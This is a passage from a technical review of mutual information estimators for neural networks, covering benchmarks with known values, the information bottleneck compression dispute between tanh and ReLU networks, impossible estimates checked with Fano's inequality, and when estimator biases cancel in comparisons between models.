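The objection does not apply to the twelve-digit experiment. Its 4,096 inputs are the entire population, and Lorenzen and colleagues treated them that way, so they had nothing to estimate. A value of 12 bits means that the layer maps every input to a different activation. Nothnagel and Geiger accept a limit of seven units for the same data because they use only the validation examples. Counting all 4,096 inputs would have given them exact values at any width.

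The objection is stronger for MNIST, because its images are a sample from a much larger population of possible digits. Lorenzen and colleagues say they leave the resulting uncertainty out of their discussion. Their MNIST values are exact for the images in the dataset, but they don't show how much information the layer would keep about handwritten digits in general.

### Making data with a known answer

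The true mutual information is unknown for ordinary networks, so several groups have built artificial data for which it is known. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) start from distributions whose mutual information has an exact formula. For example, two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ share −½·log(1 − ρ²) nats. They then stretch, bend or roll up X and Y separately. Because these changes can be undone, the mutual information stays the same, but it becomes harder to estimate. They made forty tasks this way and ran nine estimators on 10,000 samples of each.

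In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, Lee and Rhee build tests with known mutual information from real images and text. X and Y are two different pictures of the same digit, always a 0 or a 1, so they share only the digit's identity, which is 1 bit. Tiling four such digits into each picture gives 4 bits. Giving Y the wrong digit at a chosen rate produces any value in between. For text, they pair film reviews that express the same opinion, using a language model to turn each review into a list of numbers.

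Foresti and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use trained networks as the reversible transformations and also pair images by brightness, which can carry any amount of information.

### Same answer, different estimates

For comparing layers, the most useful finding is that estimates change under transformations that don't change the true mutual information. One of Czyż and colleagues' transformations rotates each point around the origin by an angle that grows with its squared distance, twisting the data into a spiral. Rotating the points back undoes this, so the true value stays the same. On three-dimensional normal data, critic-based estimates were accurate up to a true value of about 5 nats, but after the spiral transformation they were already inaccurate at 2 nats. The other estimators also generally got worse as the spiral became tighter.

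A much milder change can also affect the estimate. Foresti and colleagues took correlated normal variables and transformed each coordinate so that its values spread evenly over an interval. In 64 dimensions, both versions have a true mutual information of 128 nats. MINDE-C, which compares a diffusion model trained with knowledge of Y to one trained without it, estimated 99.6 nats for the normal version and 50.1 for the evenly spread one.

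A network layer is a transformation too. Lee and Rhee passed pairs of same-digit pictures through ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on MNIST, and estimated the information shared by the two activation vectors at each layer. The estimates were lower in the lower layers, which violates the data processing inequality, and only the upper-layer estimates were accurate. The estimates changed in steps where the size of the layer's output changes.

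Lee and Rhee suggest that lower layers contain more noise and less of what distinguishes the digits, so the critic's task is harder there. Anyone who plotted these estimates without knowing the theorem would conclude that the network creates information from layer to layer.

### Many dimensions and large values

Foresti and colleagues give average estimates for normal data with 100,000 samples, where every added dimension contributes 2 nats:

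| Dimensions | True value (nats) | InfoNCE | MINE | KSG | WKL | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.38 | 8.23 | 7.81 |
| 16 | 32 | 6.24 | 9.81 | 8.14 | 24.98 | 31.00 |
| 64 | 128 | 6.24 | 9.51 | 4.95 | 60.73 | 99.58 |

InfoNCE levels off at 6.24 nats, the logarithm of 512, which would be its limit with batches of 512. KSG's error is worse, because its estimate is lower for the 128-nat problem than for the 8-nat problem, so it would rank them in the wrong order. WKL, another nearest-neighbour method, gets closer on average, but its variance over ten runs was 573 in the last row, a standard deviation of about 24 nats.

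MINDE-C comes closest to the true value in high dimensions, but it greatly overestimates mutual information when samples are few. On the 8-nat problem, it gave 360 nats from 100 samples and 29 from 1,000, and settled near 8 only with 10,000 or more. KSG underestimated instead, giving 3.4 nats from 100 samples and rising slowly with more samples.

The same paper states that any estimator which assumes nothing about the distribution is limited to log N, which is 11.5 nats for 100,000 samples. MINDE-C's estimates went far beyond that, presumably because a trained network favours smooth functions, which is itself an assumption about the data. McAllester and Stratos's theorem allows for this, since MINDE-C offers no guarantee.

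Dimensions that carry no shared information are a separate problem for KSG. In one set of Czyż and colleagues' tasks, only two pairs of coordinates are related and the rest are noise. KSG recovered about 70% of the true value with five dimensions on each side and about 10% with 25. Its distances weight every coordinate equally, so the noise obscures the two related pairs. Estimates from critics, which can learn to ignore the noise, stayed stable.

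### A function of the input, rounded

One test by Foresti and colleagues resembles a quantised layer, because Y is simply X rounded to one of a number of equally likely levels. The mutual information is therefore the entropy of Y. With 10,000 samples, the average *errors* in nats were:

| True value | KSG | InfoNCE | MINE | MINDE-C | WKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 2.00 |
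| 6 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 1.53 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 2.02 | 2.25 | 2.95 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 6.12 | 3.93 | 4.07 | 4.96 | 10.00 |

Most of the paper's large tables list errors in this form, which are easy to misread as estimates. WKL's error equals the true value in every row, which almost certainly means that it returned zero every time. KSG was the best method here up to 8 nats and then failed abruptly. At 10 nats there are about 22,000 levels, more than twice the number of samples.

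More samples would not fix every error of this kind. Foresti and colleagues point out that mutual information can be hard to compute even when a simple statistic determines it. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.999999, the mutual information is 6.56 nats, but an error of one millionth in the correlation, about the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, could make the result infinite. Diffusion-based methods have a related problem because they always add a little noise to the data. The noise removes information stored in very fine differences between values, which is where a deterministic layer holds much of its information.

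### Images and text

Critics do better on images and text than their results on normally distributed data would suggest. Lee and Rhee found that estimates became unreliable beyond about 4 independent sources of information for normally distributed data, 36 for images and 64 for text. Enlarging the images from 100 to 10,000 pixels made no difference, and most methods stayed within 2% of the true value of 1 bit.

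No critic-based method was the most accurate on all three kinds of data. With a true value of 10 bits, one version of SMILE had the smallest squared error on normally distributed data (1.26), and another had the smallest on text (0.32). On images, NWJ had the smallest error (1.58), and every version of SMILE was above 4. InfoNCE was off by about 4 bits on all three.

These tests are easier than they look, though. A simple classifier can separate a 0 from a 1 almost perfectly, and Lee and Rhee fine-tuned the language model on the same labels that the reviews share. In a test with a true value of 2 bits, they placed the digits on unrelated background photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply once the background passed 40% of its full strength, even though the digits were still legible enough to leave the true value unchanged.

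Foresti and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on how easily a critic can find the shared content. Critics failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 photographs, in which X and Y again shared only their class, but the same critics came within 0.05 nats of the true value when a ResNet had first reduced each photograph to 512 numbers. KSG could not finish on the raw images in the time allowed, but with 16 numbers per photograph it was accurate to within 0.01 nats. So the size of the input matters less than whether an earlier network has already made the relevant information easy to find.

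The size of the critic mattered little in either benchmark. Lee and Rhee varied its depth from one layer to five, and Foresti and colleagues varied its width from 16 units to 128. But Abdelaleem and colleagues needed a wider critic for their spiral problem, because a small network cannot represent the shape of the dependence there, as it can in most of the other tests.

### No method wins throughout

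The benchmarks agree on several points. KSG takes little compute, needs few samples and is among the best methods when the data have few dimensions and the true value is modest. It fails with many dimensions, sparse relationships or strong dependence. Critics handle high dimensions if the shared content is easy to find, but their estimates level off when the true value is large. Diffusion-based estimators handle the largest values but need the most data. Methods that assume a normal distribution work very well when the assumption roughly holds. Czyż and colleagues found that one of them, based on canonical correlations, often did better than critics with small samples, though it failed on the spiral.

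All the estimators in that study performed poorly on Student distributions, which produce extreme values far more often than normal distributions. Shortening the tails with a reversible transformation helped, but the estimates remained much worse than for normal data of similar size. Czyż and colleagues could not fully explain why.

Each benchmark ends with advice to match the method to the data. The right match depends on how large the true mutual information is, how many dimensions carry it and how the network has distorted those dimensions. The advice is hard to follow for a hidden layer because these are mostly the things the researcher wanted to find out.

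## Published comparisons that contradict each other

Researchers who study real networks don't know the true mutual information, so they can't test an estimator against it. Most choose one method, track its estimates during training and draw conclusions about the network. Those conclusions often contradict each other, even for networks of the same design.

### Twenty studies by estimator

Geiger lists twenty studies in a table, with the network, data and estimator for each. In six of them, the estimated information about the input fell during training. In five it didn't, and in nine the picture was inconsistent. Grouped by estimator, the results are:

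| Estimator | Compression | No compression | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning, alone or with another method | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Kernel density only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matrix-based entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variational or neural | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Other, including exact calculation | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Every study that used binning found compression at least sometimes, and no study that used only kernel methods found it consistently. The studies also differ in network, data and activation function, so this doesn't prove that binning causes compression.

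Two of the studies, both using Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's twelve-digit data, largely avoid the estimation problem and still disagree. Vishnu Raj and colleagues trained networks with binary weights and activations, and saw information about the input fall while information about the label rose, with no separate compression phase. Thanh Tang Nguyen and Jaesik Choi used binary units that switch on at random with a learned probability, which let them calculate the information exactly. Information about the input and the label both rose throughout training, even with a training penalty meant to encourage compression. So part of the disagreement comes from real differences between networks.

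The table also covers generalisation, meaning good performance on new inputs. Of the twenty studies, two support a causal link between compression and generalisation, six argue against it, one gives evidence both ways, and eleven make no claim.

Information planes from different estimators are not comparable, so many of the contradictions and much of the agreement in the table are only apparent.

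### Tanh against ReLU

The best-known dispute is about the activation function. Saxe and colleagues explained their result with a single unit that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. They sorted its output into 30 bins. As the weight grows, the information rises and then falls to about 1 bit once almost every output lies in one of the two outermost bins. The information also rises and then falls in the noisy tanh unit that Goldfeld and colleagues trained.

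A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit. Half of the inputs are negative and give zero, while the outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh layer's estimate tends to rise and then fall on the information plane, while a ReLU layer's estimate only rises.

While the paper was still under review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote on the public review forum that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and they presented a ReLU network that showed both phases, as Lorenzen and colleagues recount. Saxe and colleagues then repeated their measurements with a kernel density estimate and a nearest-neighbour estimate. As with binning, both showed compression in tanh layers but not in ReLU hidden layers.

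This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three estimates depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in a layer of ten units adds 10 bits to its nearest-neighbour entropy estimate. If ReLU activations grow during training, that growth alone can raise all three estimates.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the effect of activation scale. They found that the largest activation in a ReLU network could differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. Saxe and colleagues had based their bins on one maximum for the whole training run, so at some epochs all of a layer's activations could fall into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead reset the bins for each layer and epoch, and also tried a kernel whose noise variance grows with the layer's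 largest activation. In one ReLU network, this adaptive kernel showed compression in two hidden layers, where a kernel with fixed noise variance had shown none in any hidden layer.

A small example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose a unit's activations for four inputs grow during training and also gather into two pairs:

| Time | Activations | Bins 0.5 wide | Bins an eighth of the largest activation |
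|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Late | 1.1, 1.2, 4.1, 4.2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The estimate rises when the bins are fixed and falls when they scale with the activations. The true I(X;T) is 2 bits at both times because the four activations always differ.

A second reason the two papers don't strictly conflict is that an average can hide compression in individual runs. Chelombiev and colleagues trained the same ReLU network from 50 random starting points. The hidden layers compressed and then fitted in some runs, only fitted in others, and barely moved in others. These differences mostly cancelled out in the average, which showed neither strong fitting nor strong compression. Saxe and colleagues had also averaged over 50 runs for the small network, so their average result stands, but it doesn't show that a ReLU network never compresses. The 2019 version of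 their paper is inconsistent on this point, since they deny in the abstract that ReLU networks have a compression phase but conclude in the discussion that functions of this kind "do not always compress".

Lorenzen and colleagues reran both original experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins and averaged 50 runs. The tanh network showed both phases at every bin count, in the layers whose curves they could tell apart. The ReLU network showed no compression with 100 bins, the number Saxe and colleagues had used. With 30 bins, the ReLU estimates violated the data processing inequality, because the estimated information about the label rose from one layer to a later one.

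Other results from Chelombiev and colleagues count against the simple rule that networks compress only when their activation functions saturate, or flatten, at both ends. Networks using ELU, Swish and centred softplus, which flatten at no more than one end, also compressed on average. Adding weight decay made the ReLU network compress strongly. The estimators adapted to each layer's scale, so shrinking activations are unlikely to explain this. Geiger suggests that weight decay may make many ReLU units inactive.

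Neither group found that compression in the hidden layers predicts accuracy. Chelombiev and colleagues found no significant correlation, although compression in the output layer did correlate with accuracy. Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network on only 30% of the data, and it compressed while it overfitted. They also trained two linear networks with similar information curves, one of which performed well on new data while the other overfitted badly.

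Saxe and colleagues also tested whether random training batches cause compression. They trained the tanh network on the full dataset at every step, which removes that randomness, and it compressed about as much as it had with random batches.

### The lost common currency

Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that with added noise, architectures "may no longer be compared in a common currency of mutual information". The noise or binning exists only in the analysis, so the researcher can choose any kind. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how well their internal activations withstand that noise, as with the pair of rescaled linear networks whose mutual information values differed by almost 3 bits.

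This concession applies to the tanh and ReLU experiment too. In the binned version, the tanh bins had a fixed width, while the width of the ReLU bins depended on the largest activation during training. Estimates of 10 bits for a ReLU layer and 7 bits for a tanh layer would therefore not show that the ReLU layer keeps 3 more bits about the input. The experiment supports only a narrower claim about the shape of each curve under its own binning, and even the shape depends on how the scale of the activations changes during training.

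### Three networks measured with trained models

Some researchers have avoided bins by training a second model to measure the information. Three such studies reached three different conclusions about when and where compression happens.

In *Direct Validation of the Information Bottleneck Principle for Deep Nets*, Elad, Haviv and colleagues (2019) tested the theory by training a network layer by layer on the information bottleneck objective. They also used the critic-based estimator MINE to track a small MNIST network during ordinary training. Because the true I(X;T) is infinite, they added noise with variance 2 to the activations before estimating mutual information.

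*Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* (Jónsson, Cherubini and Eleftheriou, 2020) also used MINE, on the much larger image classifier VGG-16, apparently without adding noise. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (Darlow and Storkey, 2019) trained an image generator, PixelCNN++, to reconstruct images from the activations of a ResNet, a network with connections that skip over some layers.

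| | Elad and colleagues | Jónsson and colleagues | Darlow and Storkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | two hidden layers of 512 units | VGG-16 | ResNet |
| Data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
| Which layers compress | none without weight decay | deep layers, early layers little or not at all | all three with reported falls, the earliest most |
| When | only with weight decay | from the first epoch | after about 5 to 10 epochs |

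Picking the best estimator would not reconcile these results, because the studies also differ in network and data. The two MINE studies do not estimate the same quantity. Elad and colleagues added noise, so they measured a finite quantity that depends on the spread of the activations. Geiger points out that this dependence explains why their estimates start near zero, when the weights are small, and why weight decay produces compression. Jónsson and colleagues added no noise, so their critic had no finite value to estimate for continuous inputs, and their curves may mainly reflect how easily it could match images to activations at each depth.

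Darlow and Storkey report the largest changes. Information about the input fell by 267 nats in the earliest of the three layers, by 120 nats in the next and by 67 nats in the last. They trained the classifier on 90,000 images and the image generators on another 90,000, then used a third set of 90,000 for the measurement. If the measurement images were the entire population, I(X;T) could not exceed 11.4 nats, so a fall of 267 nats is possible only for the much larger population of possible images. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values, so 267 nats is about an eighth of a bit per value.

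Their estimate is a lower bound:

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|t)]

Here q(x|t) is the probability that the generator assigns to the real image x given the activations t. H(X) stays the same during training, so changes in the bound can be read from the second term without estimating H(X). But the bound is lower than the true mutual information by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution of images given t and the generator's approximation of it. A falling curve can therefore mean that the layer holds less information, or that the generator recovers less of the information that is there.

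Darlow and Storkey acknowledge this by calling the quantity "usable" information, and they leave tests of the bound's quality to future work. The generated images support the idea that something changed during training. At ten epochs, images generated from the second of the three layers kept details such as background colour. At 200 epochs they were more varied, but a horse was still recognisable.

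The same method also showed compression in an autoencoder. This surprised Darlow and Storkey, since a network that learns to reproduce its input has no irrelevant information to discard. They suggest that the network learns a representation that is easier to decode, even if that loses some information. The result could also come from a change in how well the image generator uses the representation.

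In the image-generator experiments, estimated mutual information rose and then fell, which Shwartz-Ziv (2022) counts in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* as confirmation of the two learning phases. The similarity to the original curves is weak evidence for a common cause, because those curves came from binned activations in a tanh network with ten units or fewer in each hidden layer.

Two more closely matched studies both used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but Wickstrøm and colleagues used their matrix-based estimator and Jónsson and colleagues used a different one. Both found compression in the deeper layers. Wickstrøm and colleagues saw it after a fitting phase, while Jónsson and colleagues saw it from the first epoch.

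### Numbers that cannot be right

Information about the label is easier to check than information about the input, because it is finite and a network's accuracy sets a minimum for it. Geiger describes a study by Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi (2018) that used kernel density estimates on three MNIST classifiers, all with test accuracies above 95%. Yet after 50,000 epochs, the estimated label information in their final layers levelled off at about 1, 2 and 3 bits.

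The network with about 1 bit had an accuracy of 96.93%. Fano's inequality shows that this is impossible if the estimate is meant to be the true I(T;Y). The argument goes as follows:

1. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits, so I(T;Y) = 3.322 − H(Y|T).
2. The network computes its answer from T. Someone who knows only the answer is therefore at least as uncertain about the digit as someone who knows T.
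3. To recover the digit from the answer, that person must learn whether the answer is right. This takes at most h₂(e) bits on average, where e is the error rate and h₂(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.
4. If the answer is wrong, the person must also learn which of the nine other digits is correct. This takes at most log₂ 9 = 3.170 bits, and happens in a fraction e of cases.

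Together these steps give

I(T;Y) ≥ log₂ 10 − h₂(e) − e · log₂ 9

With e = 0.0307, the minimum is 3.322 − 0.198 − 0.097 = 3.03 bits. A layer with only 1 bit about the label could support at most about 58% accuracy. The estimate of 2 bits must also be too low, since accuracy above 95% requires at least 2.88 bits. Only the third network's estimate of 3 bits is possible.

The formula printed in Geiger's review adds the h₂ term instead of subtracting it, which would give 3.42 bits here, above the maximum of 3.32 bits for ten classes. The sign is evidently a mistake, and Geiger's conclusion that the kernel estimate is poor still holds.

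Geiger suggests that Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi may have added too much noise. To see how much noise can matter, suppose a perfect classifier outputs 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. With a kernel width of 1, the upper bound from Kolchinsky and Tracey's formula is only 1.21 bits, even though the output identifies every digit. The estimate is for the output after noise is added, which does carry little information about the label.

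Elad and colleagues' estimate of label information ended at about 2.2 bits. If that were the true I(T;Y) for ten classes, accuracy could not exceed about 84%. But they deliberately measured noisy activations, so the estimate may be correct for the noisy layer but misleading about the network.

Some of Jónsson and colleagues' estimates also violate the data processing inequality. At the end of training, the estimated information about the label exceeded the estimated information about the input in layers 13 to 16 of VGG-16, which is impossible for the true values.

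Geiger's other example comes from *Utilizing Information Bottleneck to Evaluate the Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cheng, Lian and colleagues, 2019), which proposed judging networks by their paths on the information plane. The method bins the output probabilities and uses the label information before the compression phase to measure how well a network can fit the labels. On MNIST, a three-layer fully connected network had a higher estimate of label information than a six-layer convolutional network, despite its much lower accuracy.

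Unlike the 1-bit estimate, this reversal does not prove an error, because label information and accuracy can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine digits. Its answers carry 2.54 bits about the label. Classifier B is right only 80% of the time, but when it misreads a digit, it always answers with the next one up (0 for a 9). Its answers carry 2.60 bits because its errors are predictable.

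Binning could also explain why Cheng and colleagues' measure ranked the worse classifier first. An uncertain network spreads its outputs over many cells, and if every image has its own cell, the estimated mutual information with the label is the full 3.32 bits at any accuracy.

### Why the comparisons fail

Changing the estimator can reverse a conclusion about nearly identical networks. Saxe and colleagues found no compression, or discarding of information, in the hidden layers of a ReLU network for MNIST that had one layer of 1,024 units followed by layers of 20 units. Wickstrøm and colleagues found compression with both ReLU and tanh in a network with a 1,000-unit layer followed by three 20-unit layers. Morteza Noshad and colleagues, who combined binning with a random hash function, also found compression with both activation functions in a network of 1,024-unit and 20-unit layers.

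The same problem can arise within one paper. Saxe and colleagues' kernel upper bounds fell below their binned estimates for the same MNIST layers. If one laboratory used the kernel bound on model A and another used binning on model B, B could get the higher estimate even if the two models were identical. In 2026, Spiridonov and colleagues still cautioned that such results "depend heavily on the estimator".

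Using one estimator for both models does not make their estimates comparable if their layers differ in width or scale. Saxe and colleagues applied a single set of ReLU bins to every layer, which gave layers with small activations low estimates. Adaptive estimators correct for scale, but a wider layer still has more cells for its activations to fill.

*Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* (2026) plots mutual information estimates for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a randomly initialised copy of each. A trained network and its copy have the same widths, so width can't explain a gap between their estimates, although a change in activation scale during training might. Width could, however, contribute to a gap between VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

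A comparison can also fail because the estimates for both models have reached their maximum. Vinayak Abrol and Jared Tanner used a kernel estimate to track mutual information in a 200-layer MNIST network. With both tanh and ReLU, the estimates in all but the last layer quickly reached log N for the input and log 10 for the label. If two layers both reach log N, the estimates don't show which one keeps more of the input. Geiger finds the same pattern in the convolutional layers of image networks, which appear to give every image in the dataset its own representation throughout training.

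Measuring more finely does not help, and simplifying the network makes it perform worse. In Lorenzen and colleagues' MNIST networks with 8-bit activations, layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units gave curves that changed during training, but accuracy reached only about 90%. Networks whose narrowest layer was wider, or that had no narrow layer, exceeded 95%, but their estimates stayed at the maximum for every layer except the last. On the twelve-digit task, reducing the precision to 4 bits separated more of the layers, but the network fitted the data less well.

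## Relative comparisons: when the errors cancel and when they do not

No estimator reliably gives the true mutual information for a real network, but one estimator applied in the same way to two models might be wrong by the same amount for both. That error would then cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The proposal is therefore to keep the estimator, its settings and the data fixed, and to compare models only by the difference, ratio or ranking of their estimates.

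The argument that inflated estimates can still support relative comparisons is older than the dispute about neural networks. *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014), a study of binning, proves that doubling the number of partitions raises the estimated mutual information for any set of samples. According to the paper, this is harmless when working out which variables in a network are connected, provided the estimates rank the pairs of variables in the same order as the true values.

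*On Mutual Information Neural Estimation for Localization* (2025) similarly finds that biased estimates from trained critics can still be useful for comparisons. It tests MINE on different placements of the reference points in a positioning system and compares the estimates with values from Monte Carlo simulation. Placements with more information mostly got higher estimates, which is usually enough to find a better placement. In the setting where every critic's estimate was too low, the largest critics came closest to the simulated values, but the medium-sized critics' estimates correlated better with those values. So the critic with the smallest error isn't necessarily the best one for comparing placements.

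### What the bias has to look like

Write the estimate for model m as

Î(m) = I(m) + b(m)

where b(m) is the bias, the average error that the procedure makes on that model. For two models A and B,

Î(A) − Î(B) = [I(A) − I(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)]

The estimated **difference** is right only if b(A) = b(B), meaning that the bias is a fixed offset.

The estimated **ratio** is right only if the bias is the same percentage of the true value for both models, that is, if b(A)/I(A) = b(B)/I(B). A fixed offset meets this condition only if it is zero or the two true values are equal. A procedure that gets differences right will therefore usually get ratios wrong, and vice versa.

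A correct **ranking** requires a weaker condition. If A truly holds more information, its estimate stays ahead as long as the bias in favour of B, b(B) − b(A), is smaller than A's true lead, I(A) − I(B).

Suppose A holds 6 nats and B holds 3:

| Type of error | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 nat too high for both | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
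| Half the true value for both | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Highest average InfoNCE estimate, batches of 128 | 4.58 | 2.86 | 1.72 | 1.60 |
| 4 nats too low for A only | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.67 |

In the InfoNCE row, the ranking survives because the limit on InfoNCE rises steadily with the true value, but the difference shrinks by almost half. It shrinks more near the ceiling. Poole and colleagues found that once InfoNCE saturates, the size of its bias grows linearly with the true mutual information, so nearly all of any further increase is missing from the estimate.

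Even the ranking can fail. In the rounding test by Foresti and colleagues, InfoNCE and KSG both underestimate, so subtracting their average errors from the true values gives the average estimates:

| True value (nats) | InfoNCE | KSG |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| 6 | 5.41 | 5.76 |
| 7 | 5.82 | 6.60 |
| 8 | 5.98 | 7.12 |
| 9 | 6.04 | 5.99 |
| 10 | 6.07 | 3.88 |

For true values of 4 and 6 nats, either InfoNCE or KSG would give a tolerable difference. For 7 and 10 nats, InfoNCE keeps the order but shrinks the 3-nat gap to a quarter of a nat. KSG's estimate for the 10-nat case is lower than its estimate for the 4-nat case, so comparing the two by difference, ratio or ranking gives the wrong result.

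In these tests the true value is the only thing that changes. Two models also differ in the width, scale and shape of their activations, and each of these affects b(m) even when I(m) stays the same. For a binned layer, one such effect has a formula. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the leading term of the plug-in bias for two discrete variables with r and s possible values and n samples:

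b ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n) nats

Suppose we estimate the information between a binned layer and a ten-class label from 10,000 inputs, and every combination of cell and class can occur. The estimate is about 0.09 nats too high for a layer with 200 cells and about 0.01 nats too high for a layer with 20, so the first layer would lead by 0.08 nats even if both held the same information about the label. Using the same number of inputs and the same bin width doesn't remove this gap, because the layers still fill different numbers of cells. Subtracting the formula's value from each estimate removes most of the gap when the number of inputs is large compared with the number of combinations.

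Subtracting one estimate from another can cancel bias, but if their random errors are independent, the difference has more random error than either estimate. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14 nats.

### Two deterministic networks with nothing to compare

For ordinary deterministic networks the algebra gives a blunter result. On a dataset of N inputs, I(A) and I(B) are almost always both log N, so they drop out:

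Î(A) − Î(B) = b(A) − b(B)

The whole difference is estimator behaviour. With continuous inputs both true values are infinite, and their difference isn't even defined.

A small case shows how little a fixed procedure guarantees here. Network A sends four equally likely inputs to 0.12, 0.14, 0.62 and 0.64, as in the binning example. Network B sends the same inputs to 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. Both true values are 2 bits. With bins starting at 0:

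| Bin width | Network A | Network B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | A |
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 2 bits | B |
| 0.01 | 2 bits | 2 bits | neither |

At width 0.5, all four of B's activations fall into one bin, while A's two pairs fall into different bins. At width 0.1, B's activations fall into four separate bins, while each of A's pairs still shares one. Each row is a fair comparison by the usual standard, because it uses the same estimator, setting and data for A and B. The finer bins subdivide the coarser ones, so neither estimate can fall as the width shrinks. But B's estimate rises while A's stays the same, which reverses their order.

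The order of A and B can also reverse in kernel estimates when the kernel width changes. At a width of 0.5, Kolchinsky and Tracey's upper bound is 0.32 bits for A and 0.07 bits for B. At 0.1, the values are almost equal, at 1.01 bits for A and 0.98 bits for B. At 0.03, B has the higher value, with 1.15 bits for A and 1.99 bits for B.

Agreeing on one width in advance does not help either, because the researcher does not control the scale of the activations. If network B's activations were ten times larger, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, B would lead by 2 bits to 1 at width 0.5. The next layer could undo this change, as it could with the halved activations.

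At any one bin width, the estimate still reflects how many groups of activations the bins separate. Network A has two tight clusters, and network B has four evenly spaced points over a shorter range. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore recommend binned estimates as a simple way to track changes in clustering. Their recommendation fits tracking one network through training better than comparing two, since a layer keeps the same number of units during training. To compare two networks, a researcher would learn more from estimates at many bin widths than from one. As the bin width shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, A's estimate stays at 1 bit while B's climbs from 0 to 2 bits. This contrast reveals the clusters in A, which no single row shows.

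### A fixed offset between language models

Errors sometimes cancel in comparisons where the true quantities can differ. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied how much information a summary Z carries about the original document X. In their systems, a small language model, the compressor, summarises a long document and a larger one answers questions from the summary. Because the compressor picks its words partly at random, Z is not a fixed function of X, so the mutual information is finite and can differ from one compressor to another.

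Their estimator works directly with the probabilities that a language model assigns to text:

1. Take N = 20 documents and generate 20 summaries of each.
2. For each summary, compute its probability given its own document.
3. Compute its average probability over all 20 documents, its own included.
4. Take the logarithm of the first number divided by the second, and average over all summaries.

As with InfoNCE, the true match is part of the average, so the estimate can never exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats.

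The compressor itself is the natural source for the probabilities, but He and colleagues found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes give high probability to nonsense. For most of their measurements they therefore took the probabilities from a proxy, a language model of 7 to 8 billion parameters from a different family. This adds a bias that depends on the proxy. They repeated the measurement on one dataset of clinical records with Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as proxies. Changing the proxy moved the curve of information against compressor size up or down by a fixed amount without changing its slope.

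The term b depends on the proxy but not on the compressor, so it cancels when we subtract one compressor's estimate from another's. The finding that larger compressors pass on more information holds for all three proxies.

A fixed offset cancels in differences but not in ratios, and the study's main figure is a ratio. He and colleagues report that a Qwen-2.5 compressor with 7 billion parameters conveys 5.5 times as much information per token (a word or part of a word) as one with 1.5 billion. This ratio is less sensitive to an offset than it might seem, because the larger model's summaries were 4.6 times shorter, which leaves a factor of only about 1.2 for the total information. Most of the 5.5 therefore comes from the token count, which no proxy affects. A ratio of the information estimates alone would be fragile. For example, estimates of 0.5 and 2.5 nats differ by a factor of 5, but adding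 an offset of 0.5 nats to both reduces the factor to 3.

The errors also stop cancelling when the compared models come from different families. He et al. used Qwen-2.5-7B as the proxy for Llama compressors and Llama-3.1-8B for Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 compressors. On the clinical records, estimates for the Llama compressors stayed far below the 3.0-nat ceiling, while those for the largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 compressors reached it. Some of that gap may be the offset between the two proxies. Using the same proxy for every family would remove this problem but might create another, if a Qwen proxy assigns unusually high probability to text from a Qwen compressor.

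The ceiling of 3.0 nats also limits the comparison. On a set of financial reports, the estimates reached it with compressors of only 3 billion parameters, so they cannot rank larger compressors. An offset can't stay constant at the ceiling, because no proxy can raise a curve above it.

### The same winner under three estimators

Another defence is to change the estimator and check whether the ranking stays the same. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for robot learning in *MVP-LAM*. They trained a model to turn the change between two video frames into a short code, called a latent action, which can stand in for the robot movement that the video doesn't record. A good code should carry a lot of information about that movement. The code takes finitely many values, so its mutual information with the movement is finite and can differ between models.

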